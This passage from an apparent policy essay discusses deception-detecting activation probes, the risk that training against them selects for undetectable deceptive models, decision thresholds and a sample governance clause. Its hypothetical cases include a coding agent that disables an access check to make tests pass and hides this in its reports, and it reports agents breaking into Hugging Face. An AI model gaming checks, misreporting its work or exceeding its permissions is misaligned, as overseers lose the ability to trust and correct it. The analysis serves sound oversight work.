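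Choosing among saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, can cause the same problem. If a developer compares 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest deception score, that score may reflect honesty, chance, or a weakness of the probe on that checkpoint. Scoring the checkpoint again with the same probe on new prompts can rule out chance, but ruling out a weakness of the probe requires a different kind of evidence.

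If the required response to an alarm is to retrain the model, and developers then use the same probe to check whether the problem is fixed, the process selects for models that don't set off the probe, even if they are still deceptive. A rule can guard against this by requiring a different check before normal work resumes.

### Should developers keep probes out of training?

Developers have faced a similar choice over the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI says it keeps this reasoning from the automated graders that score models in training, because penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the suspicious text without removing the behaviour. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier research by Baker and others found that penalties based on a chain-of-thought monitor sometimes failed to stop cheating and made the reasoning less revealing. Wong and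 colleagues also cite evidence that grading only a model's outputs may make its reasoning less revealing too, so keeping the reasoning from graders may not fully prevent the problem.

Many researchers think that activations need at least as much protection. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, reports that some people in AI safety call training on them "the most forbidden technique". They mainly argue that developers need a test the model hasn't been trained on. According to one reply to Nanda's post, a developer can check a model's written reasoning if training has made its behaviour look good, and can check its activations if the reasoning is no longer trustworthy. After training on the activations too, the developer may have nothing left to check.

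In the same reply, the author expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to stop cheating unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring. The author thinks companies should instead have to show that it doesn't.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and is one of the three researchers behind the coding experiment, replies that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why developers may train on behaviour but not on activations, and thinks the answer depends on evidence nobody had when he wrote. Activations might also let developers train on things that are hard to specify from outside, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

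He also questions how much developers would lose. "We don't have lie detectors that I trust," he writes, so it's unclear whether interpretability works as a final test. Interpretability is also a broad category, so training that breaks a linear probe might leave a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept intact.

Nanda is more cautious about refitting a probe repeatedly during training, because he expects this to produce models that are hard to probe at all. The evidence is mixed. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located an unwanted concept and removed it. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could barely detect the concept afterwards, although the network still used it and a nonlinear probe could still detect it. But in their experiment on harmful answers, a new linear probe worked after training whether or not they had refitted the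 probe used during training.

One compromise is to train with one probe and reserve another as a held-out check, but this only works if the two have different weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tested the idea with language models that judged whether code was cheating. Over three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges held out of training fell by 30–34%. The confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, keeping a judge out of training didn't make it independent, and two probes trained on similar data could share even more weaknesses.

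A held-out probe also loses its value if the developer uses its results to guide training. The first alarm is independent evidence. But if the developer then adjusts the model until the alarm goes away, the probe has become part of model selection, and the next check needs a new held-out probe. Restricting who can see the scores and how often they can run the probe would keep the probe useful for longer.

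To justify training with probes, a developer would need to show that a probe fixed before training still detects deception after a full-length run at frontier scale. The developer could set aside a probe and its threshold, train one model with a different probe and a second model without any, and then use logs to find each model's false reports. The method would have succeeded if the first model made fewer false reports than the second and the held-out probe caught as large a share of the first model's false reports as of the second's. Detecting deception with a new probe fitted after training would be weaker evidence, because a developer can only fit a probe for kinds of deception that it already has examples of.

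If training succeeds in making false reports rare, this test will be harder to run. To be 95% confident that the held-out probe catches at least 80% of false reports, a developer would need 14 false reports even if the probe caught them all, because a probe that catches 80% would catch all 14 with a probability of about 0.044 (0.8^14). If the trained model makes a false report in one run out of 1,000, finding 14 means checking about 14,000 runs against logs.

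People who want to keep probes out of training have to show that a reserved probe would catch real deception that logs, behavioural tests and written reasoning miss, and that this is worth giving up its use in training. The strongest hint so far is Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on denials of a hidden goal, but researchers had trained that goal into the model. Supporters of a ban would also need to show that developers can reduce cheating about as well without probes, since removing the known cases of cheating failed in two of three runs in Goodfire's arithmetic game. They would also need a way to keep the probe's scores out of labelling screens, checkpoint selection and repeated retraining, because a ban that covers only the reward would leave these out.

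## What responses could an alarm justify, and how would the rule be written?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for a model's capabilities or use, and none of them is an internal signal. The threshold closest to scheming covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage. A model can cross it without showing any sign of deception. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that it won't sabotage anything, and expects that this argument will come to include evidence about the model's tendency to deceive. At a further threshold, where AI could automate research, the company plans alignment assessments that draw on interpretability.

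OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also organised around dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, cyber capabilities are the only ones that trigger safeguards against misalignment, and the framework gives little detail about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, but a probe did not trigger the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and an incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion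 itself, as OpenAI acknowledged. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires token-level monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases computation by about 20%. A linear probe would add far less, so the new system probably relies on more than a linear probe.

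Internal evidence has also informed decisions to release models, though less formally. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes "exploratory interpretability investigations" among seven topics that bear on whether the model could undermine its own assessment. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and describes interpretability as one source for the alignment assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, presents the features as a way to understand why the model behaves as it does.

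Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The policy does not require them to act on any probe score or feature.

### Probes that already screen for misuse

The closest precedent in use is probes that catch dangerous requests from users. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and research by Kramár and colleagues informed that system.

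Misuse is an easier target than scheming because training examples are easier to label and produce. For Kramár and colleagues' training data, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short attack requests, along with harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. An expert can usually label such a request by reading it, though some are borderline. Labelling scheming is harder because the label depends on what the model secretly believes. Researchers can also produce new attacks as needed. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise known attacks as stories, then used another automated check to confirm that the responses were still harmful.

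Even so, the probe chosen for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those disguised as stories. It missed 3% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while a simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99%.

One tested system gives its probe two thresholds. It lets a request through if the score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and has a language model judge the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A safety response could use the same arrangement, with an uncertain score leading to a closer look instead of a final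 decision.

### How certain does a developer need to be?

The answer depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a response is deceptive. Acting on an honest response has a cost F, such as staff time or lost business. Failing to act on a deceptive one has a cost M, which is the harm that acting would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM, so acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F. Rearranged, this is

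p > F/(F + M).

In the earlier example of a million responses, the probe raised 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so an alarm had a 0.94% chance of being true. Acting on such an alarm is worthwhile only if M is more than about 105 times F. The table applies the rule to five possible responses, using invented values for M and F.

| Response | Cost if needless (F) | Loss prevented (M) | Probability needed | Evidence that would be enough |
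|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the full record | $0.01 | $10 | 0.1% | One alarm (0.94%) |
| Block an irreversible step until someone checks it | $50 | $20,000 | 0.25% | One alarm (0.94%) |
| Have a person compare the transcript with the logs | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% | One alarm (0.94%) |
| Run a targeted audit | $5,000 | $100,000 | 4.8% | An alarm and an independent second check (13%) |
| Halt the deployment | $5 million | $20 million | 20% | Evidence about the model, not just one response |

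Whether to halt a deployment depends on what the model will do next, so p has to be the probability that the model will go on to cause the $20 million loss. Proof that one response was deceptive doesn't establish that probability. The lie may have been about something trivial, or the model may tell such lies only in one unusual situation.

A response can also be worthwhile but require more staff time than is available. Reviewing all 10,094 alarms at 20 minutes each would take one person about 84 working weeks.

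People disagree about M by several orders of magnitude, because some think that missing a scheming model could be catastrophic. Even without agreeing on M, developers can use the formula to work out when a probe is useful. In the example, the probe can change the decision only if M is between 105 and about 198,000 times F. Below that range, the developer shouldn't act even on an alarm. Above it, the developer should also act on responses without an alarm, because about one in 198,000 of them is still deceptive. Using a script to compare an agent's report with its logs may take little enough compute to do on every run, with or without an alarm.

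Kramár and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they set their threshold. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity requests. These weights apply to rates, so the relative harm they imply for a single false alarm and a single missed attack depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses makes sense when a missed attack is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

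### Matching the response to the evidence

In 2024, Anthropic sketched a graded set of responses to sparse-autoencoder features as part of a hypothetical safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to deploy. Anthropic did not present the sketch as a policy or a plan, and noted that supervised probes could serve in a broadly similar argument.

The developer in the sketch sorts features into moderate and high concern. Deception is of moderate concern because a single instance is unlikely to do much harm. When a deception feature activates, the system highlights it to the user and, with permission, logs the conversation. An intention to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, and the system ends the session when that feature activates. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If researchers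 find that the model attempted a plan that would have been extremely harmful, the developer also stops using closely related models and tells the public.

The "handful" limit requires a very low false-positive rate. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of responses would produce five false alarms in about 500 responses. If a model writes a million responses a day and the developer can accept five false alarms a year, the false-positive rate can be at most about one in 73 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 219 million independent honest responses without an alarm. Current probes therefore can't support automatic withdrawal after a few alarms, unless other evidence has to confirm each alarm.

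### A sample clause

The clause below is for a company whose internal coding agent completes about 20,000 runs a day. All the names and numbers are invented.

1. **Target.** This rule covers false reports by the agent about its own work.
2. **Probe.** The company scores every run with probe D3, which it fitted to version 7.2 of the model. A run without a score counts as an alarm.
3. **Unit.** The unit is one complete run, and its score is that of its highest-scoring turn.
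4. **Honest reference set.** The safety team takes a random sample of recent runs, no two from the same task, and removes any whose report the tool logs contradict. It continues until 5,000 runs remain.
5. **Threshold.** An alarm is a score above the second-highest score in the reference set. The company may rely on D3 only if this threshold also catches at least 20 of 100 known false reports.
6. **Immediate action.** After an alarm, the system saves the run and blocks any irreversible step. A reviewer who doesn't know which runs raised alarms compares the agent's report with the logs.
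7. **Corroboration.** An alarm counts as corroborated if the logs contradict the report and the reviewer has ruled out a logging fault.
8. **Further action.** After a corroborated alarm, the agent loses write access for that kind of task and the safety team audits it. The company suspends the model if corroborated alarms on three unrelated tasks within 30 days show that the agent hid actions it had no permission to take.
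9. **Deadline.** The reviewer has 24 hours and the audit team has seven days. If either misses the deadline, the restriction stays in place and the case goes to the board's safety committee.
10. **Decision-maker.** Only the head of safety may lift a restriction. This person doesn't report to anyone responsible for launching products.
11. **Record.** The company records every alarm, decision and reason, and gives the record to an outside auditor every three months.
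12. **Recalibration.** The threshold expires after 90 days, or as soon as the company changes the model's weights, system prompt or tools. Until the safety team sets a new one, a person must approve every irreversible step.
13. **Training ban.** Nobody may use D3's scores or alarms to train the model, label data, choose between checkpoints or decide whether retraining has worked.

The rule targets false reports because reviewers can check reports against logs. It names the probe and the model version so that the company can't switch to a more lenient probe after an alarm. It treats unscored runs as alarms because otherwise the easiest way to avoid alarms would be not to monitor.

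Scoring a run by its highest-scoring turn also lets the system block a step before the run finishes, because the run exceeds the threshold as soon as one turn does. This works only if the system computes the score before it carries out the step.

With 5,000 independent honest runs, setting the threshold at the second-highest score keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The average rate is about 0.04%, or eight false alarms a day. If the agent misreports its work as often as GPT-5.4 did in ChatGPT traffic, about 259 times in 100,000, and each run ends with one report, there would be about 52 false reports a day. A probe that caught 20% of them would raise about ten true alarms a day, so more than half of all alarms would be true.

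Catching 20% at such a strict threshold is demanding. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught about 19% at a looser threshold, which flagged 1% of neutral turns. If D3 fails the requirement, the company can't rely on it, and a person has to approve irreversible steps until the safety team has a probe that passes.

The condition for suspension is narrower than that for an alarm because ordinary false reports are too common. If any three false reports were enough, the company would suspend the model on its first day at a rate of ten true alarms a day. The probe also raises about 240 false alarms in 30 days. If faulty logs made 2% of these look like hidden, unauthorised actions, the company would have an 86% chance of wrongly suspending the model that month. If the reviewer's checks reduced the share to 0.1%, the chance would be about 0.2%.

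Under this deadline, the restriction remains until someone decides, so delay hurts the people who want the agent working again. Choosing the decision-maker needs equal care. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and one designated officer. OpenAI planned to take its review of the Hugging Face incident to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. A committee may be slower, but a single executive who is also responsible for the company's revenue has a conflict of interest.

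The record has to include the reasons for lifting restrictions, so that an auditor can notice if the head of safety dismisses every alarm as role-play. Recalibration guards against drift, and the training ban guards against evasion. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on a related risk, "Goodharting", which happens when optimising for a measure makes it less reliable.

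Gao lists eight things that a claim about a monitor should specify. The clause leaves out one of the most useful, a comparison with a monitor without access to activations. The company should run a text monitor on the same runs at the same false-positive rate. If the text monitor catches the same false reports, the company could use it instead, and outsiders could check it more easily.

### Three cases under the clause

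Suppose an agent triggers a single alarm while updating a company's security training. The system blocks it from publishing the new pages. A reviewer finds that every claim in the agent's report matches the logs, and that the highest-scoring turn was a sample phishing email the agent had been asked to write. The head of safety lifts the block that afternoon.

The drawback is a few hours' delay. The record should state that the report matched the logs, not that the model is honest, because the check covered only one run. Until the next recalibration, the safety team shouldn't raise the threshold to prevent similar alarms. If phishing exercises are a normal part of the work, they will appear in the next reference set in their usual proportion.

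**Repeated alarms with contradicting logs.** Over two weeks, the agent triggers alarms on four unrelated tasks. In one, its report is accurate. In the other three, it reports that all tests passed, but the logs show that it made them pass by switching off an access check, which it had no permission to change. It left this out of its reports.

The agent loses write access for that kind of task after the first corroborated alarm, and the company suspends the model after the third. The probe picked these runs out of 280,000, but the logs justify the suspension, even if the probe's scores turn out to be meaningless. The logs don't show why the agent hid what it did, which is a question for the audit.

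**Alarms that stop after retraining.** The company retrains the suspended model on examples of accurate reports. D3 then raises no alarms in 20,000 runs, and the product team asks to end the suspension.

The clause doesn't allow this. The company fitted D3 to the old weights, so its threshold expired when the weights changed, and the lack of an alarm could be due to drift or evasion rather than honesty.

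The safety team therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on D3. It could run each of the three tasks 100 times with the old model and 100 times with the new one, and compare the reports with the logs. If the old model hid unauthorised actions in 30 of 300 runs and the new one in none, the team can be 95% confident that the new model's rate on those tasks is below about 1%. The team should then try new tasks with similar temptations, because the model may have learned to behave well only on these three. If the new model still hides unauthorised actions without triggering D3, the suspension continues and the company needs a new probe.

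This case also shows a problem with the training ban. The company found the false reports through D3's alarms, so any retraining that corrects them indirectly uses the probe. A total ban would prevent the company from fixing known problems. A workable compromise is to allow training on false reports that the logs have confirmed, but never to count a later absence of D3 alarms as proof that the training worked.

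### Can a developer explain any alarm away?

Developers and their critics have already argued over whether a written trigger applied. In February 2026, they disagreed about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model to reach its "high" level of cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). Safety experts claimed that, at this level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown.

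That dispute concerned an ability that people can test. A high probe score would leave more room for argument, since the developer could blame role-play, unusual wording or a change in the model, and might well be right. The clause can't prevent such explanations, but it can make the restriction start automatically, so that the developer has to justify ending it.

A company can also rewrite the rule. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's move to version 3.0 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders little time to object. A stronger rule would require a waiting period before any change takes effect and apply the old wording to any alarm raised before the change.

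There is a reasonable case for flexibility, however. When Anthropic stopped using evaluations fixed in advance in 2024, it argued that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. An ordinary model update can likewise make a probe obsolete, so the clause fixes the method for setting a threshold but allows the threshold itself to change. The clause also sets only a minimum response. According to Anthropic (2026), the company remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require it, and a company with a probe trigger should keep that freedom too.

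### Does a strict rule invite tuning?

If alarms delay work, people have a reason to raise the threshold. The clause doesn't let them set it directly, but they could influence the reference set. The second-highest of 5,000 scores sets the threshold, so two runs with unusually high scores could raise it enough to stop the probe from triggering alarms. This could happen without any cheating, for example if someone added a few runs of crime fiction in the sincere belief that the sample needed more variety.

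Random sampling makes the rule harder to game, and the requirement to catch 20 of 100 known false reports limits the damage from gaming. The company could also game that requirement by filling the 100 cases with obvious lies. An outside auditor should therefore choose the cases, keep them secret, and replace any that the company has seen.

The opposite temptation is to set the threshold so low that staff get hundreds of alarms and stop reading them carefully. To detect this, the auditor can check the record for how long reviewers spend on each run and how often they notice the known false reports mixed in with real work.

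### How can outsiders check?

Outsiders can't calculate a probe score without the model's activations, and companies guard the weights needed to produce them. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers a nearly complete copy of its risk report and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company's reasoning in public but must not reveal technical secrets such as the model's architecture. The policy requires a full review only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Version 3.2 also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request one. Reviewers can judge the report's arguments, but they can't confirm from the report alone that a probe was switched on.

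Developers can miss such failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier, which it hadn't noticed earlier.

Regular tests with known cases could reveal a gap like that much sooner, without giving the auditor any activations. Each month, the auditor could send ten stored runs with known false reports through the live system and check whether alarms appear in the record. If the probe normally catches 30% of such reports, a working probe has about a 3% chance of missing all ten. If none of the ten raised an alarm, the auditor would have good reason to investigate.

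To show later that it hasn't changed the rule, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the probe, threshold and reference set before using them. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. An auditor with access to the company's computers can then check the files against the published hash and rescore a random sample of stored runs. These checks show that the company used the probe it promised, but not that the probe detects deception.

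### What would justify relying more heavily on internal signals?

Anthropic's 2024 sketch sets a much higher standard for internal signals when a safety argument relies mainly on them. The hypothetical developer tests its features on three models trained to be misaligned in different ways. Features of concern activate every time these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off prevents the misbehaviour, which suggests they help to cause it. The developer also estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour, and trains its autoencoder on enough data to find a behaviour planted with that number of examples.

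Finally, in the sketch, a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team always catches them. The red team knows the blue team's methods but not which features it monitors, and has to explain how each kind of misalignment could arise in real training.

Published results fall well short of this. *The Secret Agenda* found that features labelled as deception were mostly inactive when models lied, and the blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models. Anthropic judged that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. It noted that writing about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, might activate a model's feature for harmful intentions. It also warned that a model's internal representations might change during a long task, and that privacy agreements could prevent researchers from reading the conversations that raised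 alarms.

Even a perfect record in the red team's game would be weak evidence without many rounds. If the blue team catches ten misaligned models out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The blue team would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show that the rate is at least 95%. Anthropic notes that such models are difficult to make and that, over repeated games, the blue team could become good at catching only the kinds the red team knows how to build.
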